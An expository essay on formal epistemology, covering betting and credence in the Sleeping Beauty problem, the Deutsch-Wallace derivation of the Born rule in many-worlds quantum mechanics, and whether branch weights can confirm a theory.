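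Bovens and Rabinowicz show that if the players can't confer and all reason alike, none of them will sell for 2 dollars. If the bookmaker raises his offer to about 2.67 dollars, each should step forward with a probability of about 0.29. They compare this with members of an expedition voting on whether a forest contains okapis, which are hard to spot but unlikely to be mistaken for anything else. A member who saw nothing should sometimes vote yes, because her vote matters only if many others voted yes, in which case they probably saw an okapi.

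Bovens and Rabinowicz also use the puzzle to object to Bradley and Leitgeb. In Forgery, an accepted bet has a real effect with probability 1 if the coin landed tails and 0 if it landed heads. In Hallucination, the probabilities are 1 for tails and 1/2 for heads. For Alice, they are 1 if her ticket would lose and 1/3 if it would win. But every offer Beauty receives is real, whichever way the coin landed. The coin determines how many bets she will make over the two days, and it isn't obvious why that should affect the price of the bet she is being offered.

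### One price and two credences

Which odds Beauty should accept depends on how a rational person evaluates an option. On *evidential decision theory*, an option's value is what she should expect if she learned that she had chosen it. On *causal decision theory*, only what the choice would bring about counts. The two usually agree, but they can differ here because Beauty's choice is evidence of something it doesn't cause. She has the same beliefs, desires and way of deciding at every waking, so if she buys a ticket now, she can be sure that she also buys one at the other waking, if there is one. But buying now does not cause her to buy then.

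Frank Arntzenius noticed in 2002 that Beauty's bets depend on her decision theory, and Briggs worked out the consequences. Suppose Beauty is a halfer and is offered a ticket that costs q and pays 1 if the coin landed heads. If she is an evidential decision theorist, she treats buying the ticket as buying two if the coin landed tails. The ticket is worth ½(1 − q) − ½(2q) to her, so her fair price is 1/3. If she is a causal decision theorist, she counts only one loss after tails. The ticket is then worth ½(1 − q) − ½q, and her fair price is 1/2.

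The same calculation with a credence of 1/3 gives ⅓(1 − q) − ⅔q for a causal decision theorist, whose fair price is 1/3. An evidential decision theorist counts the loss twice and gets ⅓(1 − q) − ⅔(2q), so her fair price is 1/5.

| Credence in heads on waking | Decision theory | Fair price of a 1-dollar ticket on heads | Do her waking bets expose her to a sure loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Evidential | 1/3 | No |
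| 1/2 | Causal | 1/2 | Yes, from Hitchcock's bets |
| 1/3 | Evidential | 1/5 | Yes |
| 1/3 | Causal | 1/3 | No |

Bovens and Rabinowicz give an example in which a price of 1/5 leads to a loss. On Sunday, Beauty pays 30 dollars for a ticket that returns 60 if the coin lands heads. At each waking, the bookmaker pays her 10 dollars for a ticket that returns 50 if the coin landed heads. After heads she gains 30 and loses 40, and after tails she loses 30 and gains 10 twice, so she loses 10 dollars either way. Briggs proves that the two combinations with a price of 1/3 are safe, assuming that Beauty bets the same way at every waking and that accepting a bet tells her nothing about the coin. The halfer is safe only if she is a double halfer, because Draper and Pust's bets would still guarantee a loss for a halfer who follows Lewis. In *Bayesian Beauty*, Milano argues that the thirder is safe because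 her answer fits the standard Bayesian rules once we represent the problem correctly.

So the bets single out a price of 1/3 for a ticket on heads, which both the evidential halfer and the thirder would pay. As with Clara's ticket on rain, the price doesn't reveal the credence. The halfer pays 1/3 because she gives double weight to a loss after tails, and the thirder because she thinks tails is twice as likely as heads.

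The causal thirder and the evidential halfer still agree on a fair price when the betting rules change. Suppose that after tails the bookmaker picks one of Beauty's two tickets at random and refunds the other. For the causal thirder, the ticket in her hand has only an even chance of counting if the coin landed tails. At price q it is worth ⅓(1 − q) − ⅔ × ½q, so her fair price is 50 cents. The evidential halfer expects to buy two tickets and pay for one if the coin lands tails. Buying is therefore worth ½(1 − q) − ½q to her, and her fair price is also 50 cents.

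Yamada thinks the stakes explain the price better than the credence does. If you bet that a die will show an even number, and your stake doubles if you win, you should accept a profit of only 50 cents on each dollar, half of what you would need in an ordinary bet. But you shouldn't become more confident of an even number. If Beauty were twice as confident of tails as of heads *and* had twice as much at stake on tails, Yamada says, she should accept odds even worse than those we all agree are fair. Those odds give a price of 1/5 for a ticket on heads, which is the evidential thirder's price. A causal thirder can reply that the stake on the die doubles through a single choice, whereas Beauty makes a separate choice at each waking. The objection therefore works only against someone who already treats her two choices as one.

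Schwarz (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, defends the combination that others take Hitchcock to have refuted, a halfer who follows causal decision theory. In this version of the Dutch book, Beauty pays 65 dollars on Sunday for a ticket that returns 140 if the coin lands tails, and 40 dollars at each waking for one that returns 100 if it landed heads. She loses 5 dollars however the coin lands. But if she refused the ticket at this waking while expecting to buy it at any other, she would lose 65 dollars after heads and gain 35 after tails, an average loss of 15 if each is equally likely, as halfers believe. Whatever she expects to do at any other waking, buying now is better by 10 dollars on average.

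Schwarz compares Beauty with someone who plays a game against a clone and knows that the clone will make the same choice. Each does the best she can given the other's choice, but together they do badly. Christensen's husband and wife, who disagreed about rain, also lost money jointly without either being irrational. The defence reasonably answers the charge that Beauty's *credence* is at fault, but it means that on Sunday, once she holds the ticket on tails, she would pay up to 10 dollars for a guarantee that nobody will offer her bets when she wakes up.

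### Should decision theory start from prices?

If credences and fair odds can differ, one might keep the odds and drop the credences. Rees considers this option in *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, because a person who acts on the right odds always does well. But people have little access to their odds except by working them out from their credences. In the troublesome cases, Rees says, we can find the right odds only by deciding which action is most profitable and working backwards.

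Rees's solution gives Beauty an ordinary credence of 1/2 in heads and a "de se credence" of 1/3, which concerns the waking she is in. The two differ only for someone who can live through more than one of the positions she might be in. Rees contrasts Beauty with Dr. Evil, who plots on the Moon and learns that there is an even chance that scientists on Earth have created a brain with exactly his experiences. Dr. Evil can't be both himself and the brain, so on Rees's view his two credences are equal, and his credence in being the brain is 1/4. A thirder would put it at 1/3, so the contrast already relies on the halfer's way of assigning credences.

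Betting odds would be a poor foundation for a theory of rational choice. Beauty's fair price for a ticket is 1/3 if all her tickets count and 1/2 if the bookmaker refunds one of them, although her situation and her evidence about the coin are the same. The theory should explain why the price changes, and to do that it needs something that stays the same, such as her credence.

Bradley and Leitgeb argue that we can't infer credence from price in these cases. A rival response is that we can, as long as we describe the bets properly. The evidential halfer can say that Beauty's "1-dollar ticket at 33 cents" is really a bet that risks 67 cents to win 67, which is fair for someone with credence 1/2. The causal thirder can say that it is a single ticket at a third of a dollar, which is fair for someone with credence 1/3. Likewise, Alice's offer to sell is really an offer to sell if the bookmaker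 picks her, and she should price it by her credence conditional on being picked.

The rival response is right that credence still guides choice. In each of these cases, weighting what the person stands to gain or lose in each possibility by her credences gives the price she should pay. But the response doesn't restore the belief step, which infers the credence from the price. Alice rationally refuses to sell at 2 dollars, as someone more confident of mixed colours would, yet her credence is 1/2. To infer a credence from a price, we have to know what the bettor thinks she is buying. In Beauty's case, that includes whether she treats her choices at different wakings as one decision, which we can't learn from her prices.

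### Adding up errors or averaging them

Scoring credences for accuracy avoids prices but has the same problem. Suppose Beauty has credence x in heads whenever she wakes. Her squared error is (1 − x)² if the coin landed heads and x² at each waking if it landed tails.

If we add up her errors over her wakings, the expected total is ½(1 − x)² + ½(2x²). Its slope, −(1 − x) + 2x, is zero when her credence x is 1/3, which gives an expected total of 0.333, compared with 0.375 when x is 1/2. If we instead average her errors over her wakings, the expected average is ½(1 − x)² + ½x². Its slope, −(1 − x) + x, is zero when x is 1/2, which gives an expected average of 0.25, compared with 0.278 when x is 1/3.

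Kierland and Monton published this result in 2005, and a 2025 post, *Sleeping Beauty an accuracy based approach*, extends it to every strictly proper scoring rule, so choosing a different one won't settle the dispute. On Briggs's account, a causal decision theorist should add the errors from the two wakings, because an error at one doesn't cause an error at the other. An evidential decision theorist should average them. She regards an error at one waking as a sure sign of the same error at the other, so adding them would reward a credence that is too high in the outcome with more wakings. The accuracy argument, like the betting argument, therefore depends on how the two wakings are counted.

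Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, gives a new argument for 1/2. It asks which way of revising her beliefs Beauty should expect, on Sunday, to make them most accurate. An ideal thinker would never lose information, but Beauty can't avoid it, so she needs the best policy for someone who will. If only Monday's accuracy mattered, she should wake up certain that it was Monday, but after tails she would then be wrongly certain of this on Tuesday too. Schwarz therefore counts both wakings, and prefers to average their accuracy. Yet Schwarz also accepts that Beauty's evidence when she wakes supports 1/3, so on this view the rational credence is not the one that fits the evidence. *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, also by Schwarz, traces the disagreement to whether there are rational requirements on how beliefs develop over time, and concludes that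 the most plausible answer is 1/2 if there are and 1/3 if there are not.

Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, replies with a version of the problem in which Beauty has a lucid dream early on Monday and another early on Tuesday, however the coin lands. While dreaming, she doesn't know the day and has learned nothing relevant to the coin since Sunday, so her credence in heads is still 1/2. If she divides her credence evenly between the days, each of the four combinations of coin result and day gets 1/4. When the researchers wake her, she can rule out "heads and Tuesday". The other three remain equally likely, so her credence in heads falls to 1/3. Even with an uneven split, it must fall below 1/2 as long as she gave "heads and Tuesday" some credence.

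Averaging also gives different results depending on whether Beauty updates during the dream. Ackermans calculates that she ends with a credence of 1/3 if she applies Schwarz's rule twice, from Sunday to the dream and then from the dream to waking, but 1/2 if she applies it once, from Sunday to waking.

A halfer can answer that the original Beauty doesn't dream, but then a dream unconnected with the coin would have to change what she should believe about it, and it is hard to see why it would. The argument uses neither bets nor decision theory, so it avoids the tie between the causal thirder and the evidential halfer. It is strong against halfers who follow Lewis, because they accept the usual rule for learning that Beauty applies when she wakes. Double halfers reject that rule in such cases, and for them Briggs's coloured paper is the more serious problem.

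## Many-worlds quantum mechanics: betting when every outcome happens

On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs, so someone who bets on one will have a successor who wins and another who loses. The physicist David Deutsch argued in 1999 that the bettor should still bet as if each result had the probability that physics textbooks give it. The philosopher David Wallace turned this argument into a rigorous proof, and the result is now known as the Deutsch-Wallace theorem. According to *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025), this has been the dominant recent strategy for making sense of probability in a many-worlds universe.

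### Branches, weights and the Born rule

When a physicist measures an electron's spin in some direction, the result is always either "up" or "down". Before the measurement, the electron can be in a *superposition*, a combination of the two in which each has its own coefficient. Suppose the coefficient of "up" is √(2/3) and that of "down" is √(1/3). Under the *Born rule*, the probability of each result is the square of the size of its coefficient, so "up" has probability 2/3 and "down" has probability 1/3. If the physicist prepares thousands of electrons this way and measures them, about two thirds will come out "up".

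The usual textbook account has two laws. Between measurements, the quantum state changes smoothly and deterministically. During a measurement, it jumps at random to one of the possible results, with the probabilities the Born rule gives. But a measuring device is made of particles, so the smooth law should apply to it too, and that law never produces a random jump.

Everett proposed dropping the jump. The smooth law then makes the superposition spread from the electron to the device and the physicist. One part of the overall state contains an electron with spin up, a device that reads "up" and a physicist who sees "up", and another part contains the same things with "down". Contact with air, light and other surroundings soon stops the two parts from noticeably affecting each other, a process called *decoherence*. Each part then behaves like an ordinary world and counts as a *branch*. The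 *weight* of a branch is the squared size of its coefficient, so here the weights are 2/3 and 1/3.

In *Everettian Rationality* (2002), Wallace treats the physicists in both branches as future selves of the one who made the measurement. Each has the same causal and structural ties to her that any person has to an earlier self, and Wallace, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, suggests that personal identity over time may consist of nothing more than such ties.

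Like probabilities, weights are never negative and add up to 1, but Wallace separates two difficulties in treating them as probabilities. The *incoherence problem* is that someone who knows the theory and the state knows that both results will happen, so there seems to be nothing that could have a probability of 2/3. The *quantitative problem* is to explain why the probabilities, even if they make sense, should equal the weights. Since both up and down happen, we might just as well give each a probability of 1/2.

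Deutsch addressed both problems by asking how a rational person would act. He argued that a rational person who accepts many-worlds bets as if measurements had random results. But if asked whether random processes occur, Deutsch writes, "he will certainly reply 'no'". So the person acts as if up had a probability of 2/3 while being certain that up will happen.

### Two equal weights

Suppose Maya accepts many-worlds and is about to measure an electron's spin, where up and down each have weight 1/2. Bet A gives 100 dollars to her successor in the up branch and nothing to her successor in the down branch. Bet B does the reverse.

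Now suppose each successor collects any winnings and then destroys every record of the spin result. She doesn't mind, because she keeps the money and loses nothing she cares about. If Maya's preferences agree with her successors', she values bet A followed by this erasure exactly as much as bet A alone, and likewise for bet B.

But the two bets followed by erasure lead to the same physical state. Either way, there is a branch of weight 1/2 in which Maya has 100 dollars and a branch of weight 1/2 in which she has nothing, and no trace remains of which spin went with the money. Maya has no reason to prefer one description of this state to another, so she must value bets A and B equally. By Savage's method, up and down are equally probable for her. If the weights were unequal, the argument would fail, because the branch with the money would be heavier after one bet than after the other.

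A similar argument about an ordinary coin doesn't work. The coin may be perfectly symmetrical, but it lands on only one side, so something about the toss must break the symmetry. We would have to assume that the toss is equally likely to break it either way, which is already a claim about probability. In Maya's case nothing has to break the symmetry, because both results happen. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, regards this as the core of the argument, and the language of decision theory as a way of making it rigorous.

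### One third and two thirds

Now suppose up has weight 2/3 and down has weight 1/3. Bet C gives Maya's successor 100 dollars in the up branch. We can compare it with bet D, on a different measurement that has three possible results with weight 1/3 each. Bet D pays 100 dollars on each of the first two results.

After bet C, Maya's successor in the up branch can make another measurement, with two equally weighted results and no money at stake. This splits her branch into two of weight 1/3. She has her 100 dollars in both and doesn't care about the split, so Maya values bet C with the extra measurement as much as bet C alone. There are now three branches of weight 1/3, with 100 dollars in two of them. Once her successors erase the records, the state is the same as the one that bet D leads to, so she must value bets C and D equally.

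The three results in bet D have equal weights, so by the earlier argument they are equally probable for Maya. She is as willing to stake a prize on up as on two of these three results, so her probability for up is 2/3. We found Clara's probability of 0.7 for rain in the same way, by comparing rain with seven tickets out of ten. If the weights were 0.7 and 0.3, Maya's successors could split the up branch into seven and the down branch into three, giving ten branches of weight 0.1 each.

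Maya has much less freedom than Clara to choose her probabilities. Savage's axioms would have let Clara give rain a probability of 0.99, just as they let the Sahara traveller. Maya can value money and chocolate as she likes, but the branch weights fix her probabilities.

### Wallace's axioms and what they prove

Wallace first assumes that Maya has a wide range of options. She can give her successors any rewards, make measurements with any weights, and erase records. She can also make small changes to any act available to her. The other axioms concern her preferences.

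| Axiom | What it requires of Maya | Its role in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | She can compare any two acts, and her preferences form a consistent ranking | Links each bet to its version with erasure, and those versions to each other |
| Diachronic consistency | If all her successors would accept one continuation at least as gladly as another, so does she | Makes her share her successors' indifference |
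| Branching indifference | She doesn't care about extra branching that leaves all rewards unchanged | Makes the erasure and the extra measurement harmless |
| State supervenience | Her preferences depend only on the physical state that an act produces | Makes her value two bets equally if they lead to the same state |
| Microstate indifference | She doesn't care about microscopic differences within the same everyday situation | Lets us treat "having 100 dollars" as one reward |
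| Solution continuity | Very small changes to two acts don't reverse her preference between them | None; it excludes infinitely good or bad rewards and allows for infinitely many rewards |

Wallace's argument depends mainly on diachronic consistency, branching indifference and state supervenience. He defends diachronic consistency on the grounds that acting takes time. On this theory people branch trillions of times a second, and a person whose later selves constantly undid her plans could not carry any of them out. He defends branching indifference on the grounds that nobody can control branching and the number of branches has no exact value. Violating state supervenience, he argues, would mean valuing the same situation differently under different descriptions.

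Wallace proves that if Maya's preferences obey these axioms, she has a utility function, unique except for its zero and unit, such that she prefers one act to another exactly when it has the higher expected utility with branch weights as the probabilities. The theorem concerns only her preferences, and it applies to someone who is sure that many-worlds is true and knows the weights. Wallace notes that her betting would be indistinguishable from that of someone who thinks only one result will happen and matches their credences to the Born probabilities. An observer could not tell from their bets which of them was certain that up would happen.

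Deutsch's original proof relied on unstated assumptions. *Summing to Uncertainty* (2026) identifies two, one about additivity and one about *non-contextuality*, which means that the probability of a result doesn't depend on what else the device measures at the same time. Wallace had already pointed out that Deutsch needed a related assumption, that a rational person doesn't care how a device carries out a given measurement, and the later proof derives this from the axioms. Brown and Ben Porath are not fully satisfied, and write in *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle* (2020) that it is far from obviously irrational to let the probability depend on the device. They think the most plausible defence of the assumption comes from Christopher Timpson, who argued that nothing in the standard quantum account of measurement allows for such a dependence.

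### Why not count branches?

A natural alternative to the Born rule is to give each branch the same probability, since they are all equally real. With one up branch and one down branch, up then has a probability of 1/2, whatever the weights. If Maya values every dollar equally, bet C is worth 50 dollars to her. If her winning successor makes an extra measurement with two results, there are three branches and the bet is worth about 67 dollars. If the measurement has 99 results, the bet is worth 99 dollars. Maya should therefore be willing to pay almost 49 dollars to ensure that her successor makes the 99-result measurement, even though the successor herself doesn't care whether she makes it. The rule therefore can't satisfy both diachronic consistency and branching indifference.

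Defenders of the theorem also argue that there is no definite number of branches. Hilary Greaves gives three reasons in *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse*. First, decoherence picks out branches only approximately, and a slightly different way of dividing the state can greatly change their number. Second, there is no correct choice of how finely to divide the state. Third, branching is usually continuous, because it often involves positions, which vary continuously. The total weight of the branches with a given result hardly depends on how the state is divided.

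We can sensibly want more friends without knowing exactly who counts as a friend, because reasonable ways of counting friends give similar answers. But two equally good ways of dividing the quantum state could make the ratio of up branches to down branches 1 to 1 or 1,000 to 1, so someone who wants to treat all her successors equally has no way to do it. Wallace considers the suggestion that rationality still requires equal treatment, so that nobody in a many-worlds universe can act rationally. He answers that a person who can't satisfy an ideal can settle for the best available alternative.

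Critics also object to the use of decoherence. To show that branches hardly affect each other, physicists neglect parts of the state with very small coefficients, usually because the Born rule makes them very improbable. Richard Dawid and Karim Thébault therefore suspect that the argument is circular. *Incoherent?* (2025) replies that we can establish that branches exist without interpreting anything as a probability. If so, we can treat a small coefficient as just a small physical quantity, but a critic may still ask why we can neglect it.

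### Preferences that the axioms forbid

David Albert proposed a deliberately silly rule to test the theorem. Maya should multiply the weight of each branch by her body mass in that branch, because there is more of her where she is fatter. If up and down have equal weights and her successors have masses of 80 and 60 kilograms respectively, up gets a probability of 80/140, or about 0.57. Wallace answers that the rule violates diachronic consistency, because Maya would want her winning successor to gain weight and her losing successor to lose weight, and might even hire minders to make them, although neither successor wants to.

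Weights don't cause such conflicts. When a branch splits, the weights of the new branches add up to the weight of the old one, so nothing a successor does can change her share of the total. Maya can care about weights without wanting her successors to act against their own wishes.

Finkelstein (2009), in *Has the Born rule been proven?*, defends a more reasonable violator of the Born rule, an Egalitarian who wants all his descendants to do about equally well. If two results have equal weight, he prefers a bet that pays 2 or 3 dollars to one that pays 1 or 4. His descendants will each care only about their own branch, so his wishes may conflict with theirs. Finkelstein sees nothing irrational in this, because we often have concerns that we know our descendants or future selves will not share. Followers of the Born rule do too, since they care about the relative weights of branches and their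 successors generally won't. It doesn't matter that people branch trillions of times a second, since nobody makes decisions that often.

The Egalitarian's choice between 2 or 3 dollars and 1 or 4 dollars doesn't show that he breaks the axioms. A follower of the Born rule will make the same choice if the value of money grows as the logarithm of the amount, as Bernoulli proposed. The Egalitarian conflicts with the axioms when what he wants for one descendant depends on what happens to another. For example, he might want a descendant to refuse a gamble if her counterpart in the other branch has a safe income, but accept it if the counterpart is also gambling. The descendant will never hear from her counterpart, so she will choose the same way in both cases.

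Whether this is irrational depends on what a successor is. Parents often want their children to have equal shares although each child wants more, and nobody thinks such parents irrational. But something does seem wrong with a person who constantly tries to thwart her own later plans. Wallace's defence of diachronic consistency works only if the successors are Maya herself. He accepts that it isn't irrational to make a copy of yourself and force it to do an unpleasant job, as long as such cases are rare.

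The philosopher Huw Price thinks many-worlds changes what a rational person can care about. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008), he starts from the principle that a person can have preferences about anything that exists. If all the branches exist, she can have preferences about the whole branching structure as well as about what happens within each branch. The Born strategy is one way of ranking such structures, but decision theory can't require this ranking, because it tells people how to act on their preferences and not which preferences to have.

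Price imagines that a shark bites off his right leg at Bondi Beach. A clinic offers to make a copy of his left leg and attach it, and he accepts the small risks of the operation. Then he learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up legless in another ward. Price is much less happy to gain a leg at someone else's expense than at a small risk to himself. He is no happier when he learns that the other ward is in a branch of very low weight. He suggests that someone who felt this way might refuse to let any of her successors fall below a certain level for the sake of modest gains to the others. She might also like lotteries more than we do, because small sacrifices by most of her successors would make it certain that one of them wins the jackpot.

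Wallace replies that most of this fits the theorem. Someone with Price's concerns can assign much lower utility to very bad results and less utility to very good ones. She will then avoid such trade-offs while still weighting branches by the Born rule. If she refuses to risk a terrible result at any weight, she violates continuity, but we can then extend the rule to cover infinitely bad results, as decision theorists can do for ordinary gambles.

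This is a good answer to the case of the legless twin, but it doesn't cover all the preferences Price has in mind. A utility function assigns a value to what happens in one branch, so it can't express a concern about how one branch compares with another. To deal with that concern, Wallace has to rely on diachronic consistency, but this axiom is doubtful if, as Price thinks, the successors are a group of people with competing interests.

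One of Finkelstein's characters, the Stoic, satisfies all the axioms. He believes that after any bet there will be some branch, perhaps of tiny weight, in which he has all the money in the universe, and he always expects to be in that branch. So he has no preference between any two bets. The theorem still holds for him, with a utility function that gives everything the same value. Finkelstein concludes that defenders of the Born rule need another axiom. He is right, but the axiom is a modest one, and Savage similarly required that Clara not be indifferent among all consequences.

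### What a weight of 2/3 means to the bettor

Suppose we accept the axioms. Maya bets on up as if its probability were 2/3, and we can ask what she believes.

For Deutsch, probability is the number in the theorem, and it describes the choices of rational people. Maya believes that both results will happen, and in his view there is no further fact about how likely up is. Deutsch describes this as deriving a "tends to" from a "does", because claims about probability follow from a theory that contains only facts about what happens.

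Greaves thinks the weights measure how much Maya should care about each successor. In one of her examples, you can sign a form before a spin measurement. If you sign, your spin-up successor will be force-fed olives, which you hate, and your spin-down successor will get chocolate. If you don't sign, neither gets anything. You know exactly what will happen either way, but you still have to weigh one successor's interests against the other's. If the chocolate is as good as the olives are bad, you should sign when the spin-down successor has the greater weight. Greaves calls these weights a *caring measure*.

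On this reading, 2/3 isn't a credence, because Maya is certain that one of her successors will see up and another will see down. The belief step fails, and Greaves doesn't defend it, because she thinks that the theory needs a rule for action and that the word "probability" is optional. But giving up uncertainty weakens the case for the axioms. If Maya's successors are several people she cares about, it is less obvious that she shouldn't care how a measurement divides them up. Greaves rejects counting branches because the number of branches is undefined, but she concludes that the proof can't compel someone who doubts the Born rule to accept it. She thinks many-worlds theorists may have to accept as basic that a rational person cares about successors in proportion to their weights, just as most of us accept without proof that we should care about our own future.

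On the *subjective-uncertainty view*, Maya can still have an ordinary credence about which result she will see. According to Greaves, Simon Saunders argues for this by elimination. Maya shouldn't expect to see nothing, because having two successors isn't like dying. She can't expect to see both results at once, because no single mind will see both. So she should expect to see one or the other and be uncertain which, as she would be before an ordinary gamble. If this is right, her bets express a credence of 2/3 that she will see up.

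Greaves replies that Saunders has left out a possibility. Maya can expect to see up and also expect to see down, without expecting to see both together, because one of her successors will see up and another will see down. People can be uncertain only about a question that has an answer they don't know. "Which result will my only successor see?" has no answer, because Maya won't have an only successor, so she can't be uncertain about it.

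The question has an answer once the branches have separated. Baxter's *Does Probability Require a Single History?* (2026) describes a version of a case by Lev Vaidman in which the experimenters put the observer to sleep before the measurement. She wakes in one of two identical rooms, depending on the result, with a sealed record of the result in the room. Each successor knows that both rooms are occupied, but not which one she is in. This is self-locating uncertainty, like Beauty's uncertainty about the day, and a credence of 2/3 in up makes sense.

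Maya places her bets before she branches, so we need a link between her and the successor in the sealed room. Wallace suggested that if she decides rationally on a strategy now and learns nothing relevant later, she should stick to it. The successor in the room should then bet as Maya planned, at odds that match the weights. Greaves accepts the principle but thinks it obscures the reason for the bets, which is how much Maya cares about each successor. The principle is also about how to act, so to conclude that the successor's credence is 2/3, we still have to assume that her bets match her credences. Beauty's bets give us reason to be cautious about that assumption for people with several successors.

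### Chance and the Principal Principle

Wallace's reading is more ambitious than Deutsch's. It is a form of functionalism, on which probability gets its meaning from its role in rational choice, so whatever plays the role of credence in rational choice is a credence, and whatever guides credence in the right way is an objective chance. David Lewis stated this guiding role in 1980 as the *Principal Principle*, which says that if a rational person knows that the chance of an event is x, her credence in the event is x, whatever else she could know in advance. The trick coin from the discussion of accuracy, whose chance of heads was known, is an example.

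The principle seems obvious, but it is hard to say why a fact about a coin should determine what anyone believes. According to Wallace, philosophers who believe in only one world must assume the principle, whereas a many-worlds theorist can prove it using the theorem. He argues that branch weights are chances because they are part of the physical world and rational people who know them must act on them as the principle says they should act on chances.

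Brown and Ben Porath trace the disagreement between Deutsch and Wallace to their different views of what probability is. Deutsch recognises only probabilities that we can derive from rational preferences. Wallace believes in objective chances as well as credences, partly because physics seems to need them. For example, the half-life of carbon-14, about 5,700 years, doesn't seem to depend on what anyone would bet.

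They deny that the theorem justifies the Principal Principle. Wallace defines chance as whatever plays the role that the principle gives it. They call the proof that weights play this role remarkable, but say that it presupposes the principle. Wallace had hoped for a harder result, describing chance without using the principle and then proving that the principle is true of it. The theorem also seems to run in the wrong direction. Under the principle, a person who knows a chance should set her beliefs by it, while the theorem starts from her preferences and shows that they must agree with the weights. Wallace agrees that the theorem alone isn't enough, because it doesn't cover someone who doesn't know the quantum state or isn't sure that quantum mechanics is true, and he later gave further arguments for those cases.

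Brown and Ben Porath also find a tension in Wallace's claim that these chances are objective. Wallace says the weights would be the same if nobody ever bet, but also that they count as probabilities because of how they guide rational people. Brown and Ben Porath compare this to a dollar note, which has its size and colour whatever we think of it but is money only because people treat it as money. Wallace uses the comparison too, and could accept that the weights are chances only because of their role, since a functionalist expects something to be a chance because of what it does. The two sides agree about the physics and most of the mathematics, but disagree about whether guiding rational choice is enough to make something a chance.

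Whether Maya has a credence of 2/3 in up similarly depends on what counts as a credence. If a credence is whatever guides choice as her weights do, she has one, and the belief step is trivial. On the broader functionalism that Christensen's examples suggest, a credence also affects surprise, emotion and reasoning. Maya's weights may not have all of those effects, because she has no doubt about what will happen.

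Some defenders of many-worlds think it is unfair to demand a proof that weights should guide choice. The philosopher David Papineau argued in 1996 that nobody has explained why we should act on chances even if there is only one world, so a many-worlds theorist may simply stipulate that weights guide rational choice. Price objects that this misses what is special about many-worlds. He thinks a probability is a guide for making decisions under uncertainty, as a map is a guide to finding water, so there is no mystery about why we act on it. In his view, many-worlds theorists still have to show that their theory leaves us uncertain about anything.

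Baxter takes up that challenge without relying on the theorem. On this view, proving that rational people must use the weights wouldn't by itself make the weights objective probabilities, so Baxter adds the Born rule to many-worlds as a postulate, just as the textbook account postulates that the state jumps at random. The probabilities are about which result a future observer will have on record, not which results exist. Suppose a dealer shuffles the four aces and deals one to each of four players. Someone is certain to get the ace of spades, but each player has a 1/4 chance of getting it. Baxter admits that the players are different people before the deal, whereas Maya's successors all continue one person, but denies that this difference matters. It matters to anyone who agrees with Greaves, because each player can wonder which card she will get, while Maya has no such question to ask before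 the measurement.

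## Many-worlds quantum mechanics: can betting weights count as evidence?

The Deutsch-Wallace theorem applies to people like Maya, who are sure that many-worlds is true and want to know how to bet. But few people start out sure of it. Physicists accept quantum mechanics because results turn up about as often as the Born rule predicts. That evidence supports many-worlds only if branch weights can serve as probabilities when scientists test a theory, which is the truth step.

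### What one result does to two theories

Omar has credence 1/2 in many-worlds and 1/2 in a rival theory with only one world. He is about to measure an electron's spin. If many-worlds is true, both results will occur, up in a branch of weight 0.9 and down in a branch of weight 0.1. If the rival is true, only one result will occur, and up and down each have a chance of 0.5.

Omar sees up and updates by the usual rule, as the forecaster with two weather models did. For the rival, he multiplies his prior credence by the probability of up and gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If he treats weight as probability, the same calculation for many-worlds gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so his credence in it rises to 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64. If he had seen down, it would have fallen to 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17.

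But many-worlds also implies that up certainly occurs somewhere. If Omar has learned only that up occurred somewhere, many-worlds gets 0.5 × 1, and his credence in it rises to 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67. Seeing down would have raised it by the same amount.

The two methods differ even more if he makes ten such measurements. The table gives his credence in many-worlds afterwards.

| What Omar sees | If weight counts as probability | If only "this happens somewhere" counts |
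|---|---|---|
| One measurement, up | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| One measurement, down | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Ten measurements, nine up | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| Ten measurements, five up | 0.006 | 0.999 |

The method behind the last column is flawed. Omar could work out in advance that he would end up almost certain of many-worlds whatever he saw, so the experiment would not test anything. March, in *Is the Deutsch-Wallace Theorem Redundant?*, calls the suggestion that any result confirms the theory "obviously unacceptable". The method also fails to separate versions of many-worlds that assign different weights. If one version assigns "up" a weight of 0.9 and another assigns it 0.1, both imply that up occurs somewhere, so a thousand ups in a row would not favour the first.

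Omar might object that he has learned more than this, because he knows that *he* saw up. Adlam answers with an example from the philosopher John Leslie. Someone divides 100 women into groups of 95 and 5 and tosses a coin to decide which group to call Heads. If you learn that Liz is in the Heads group, you should be 95 percent confident that Heads is the larger group. But if you learn only that one of the women in the Heads group is in the Heads group, you have learned nothing.

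Liz was a particular woman before anyone put her in a group, but Omar has two successors, and before the measurement nothing singles out the one who will see up. We can identify that successor only by his result, so "the Omar who sees up sees up" is as uninformative as the second report about the women. Adlam concludes that no result could confirm many-worlds over another theory that allows the same result.

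### Adlam's two objections to the theorem

The theorem seems to offer a solution. Wallace has extended it to people who are unsure whether many-worlds is true. If their preferences obey the axioms, they act as if they were testing theories in the ordinary way, with weights in place of probabilities. After seeing up, Omar will therefore act as if his credence in many-worlds were 0.64.

Adlam's first objection is that this makes it rational to *have* that credence only if some form of behaviourism is true, and many philosophers of mind reject behaviourism.

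The belief step would have to justify Omar's calculation. On Greaves's reading of the theorem, 0.9 measures how much he should care about the successor who sees up. His 0.45 is then a credence in a theory multiplied by a degree of concern for a person, and he compares it with 0.25, a credence multiplied by a chance. Adlam points out that we would never let our concern for the people in a theory affect our credence in the theory. It would be absurd to think a theory of earthquakes less likely because we are fond of the people it puts in danger. On the subjective-uncertainty view, Omar instead multiplies real uncertainty about which theory is true by what Adlam considers only an impression of uncertainty about the result.

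Adlam also doubts that we can read credences about such strange hypotheses from behaviour. Most of us act as if we were not brains in vats, so an observer would infer that we think the possibility very unlikely. But Adlam ignores it for other reasons, having no idea how likely it is or what to do if it were true. A physicist who never lets many-worlds affect a decision might be in the same position.

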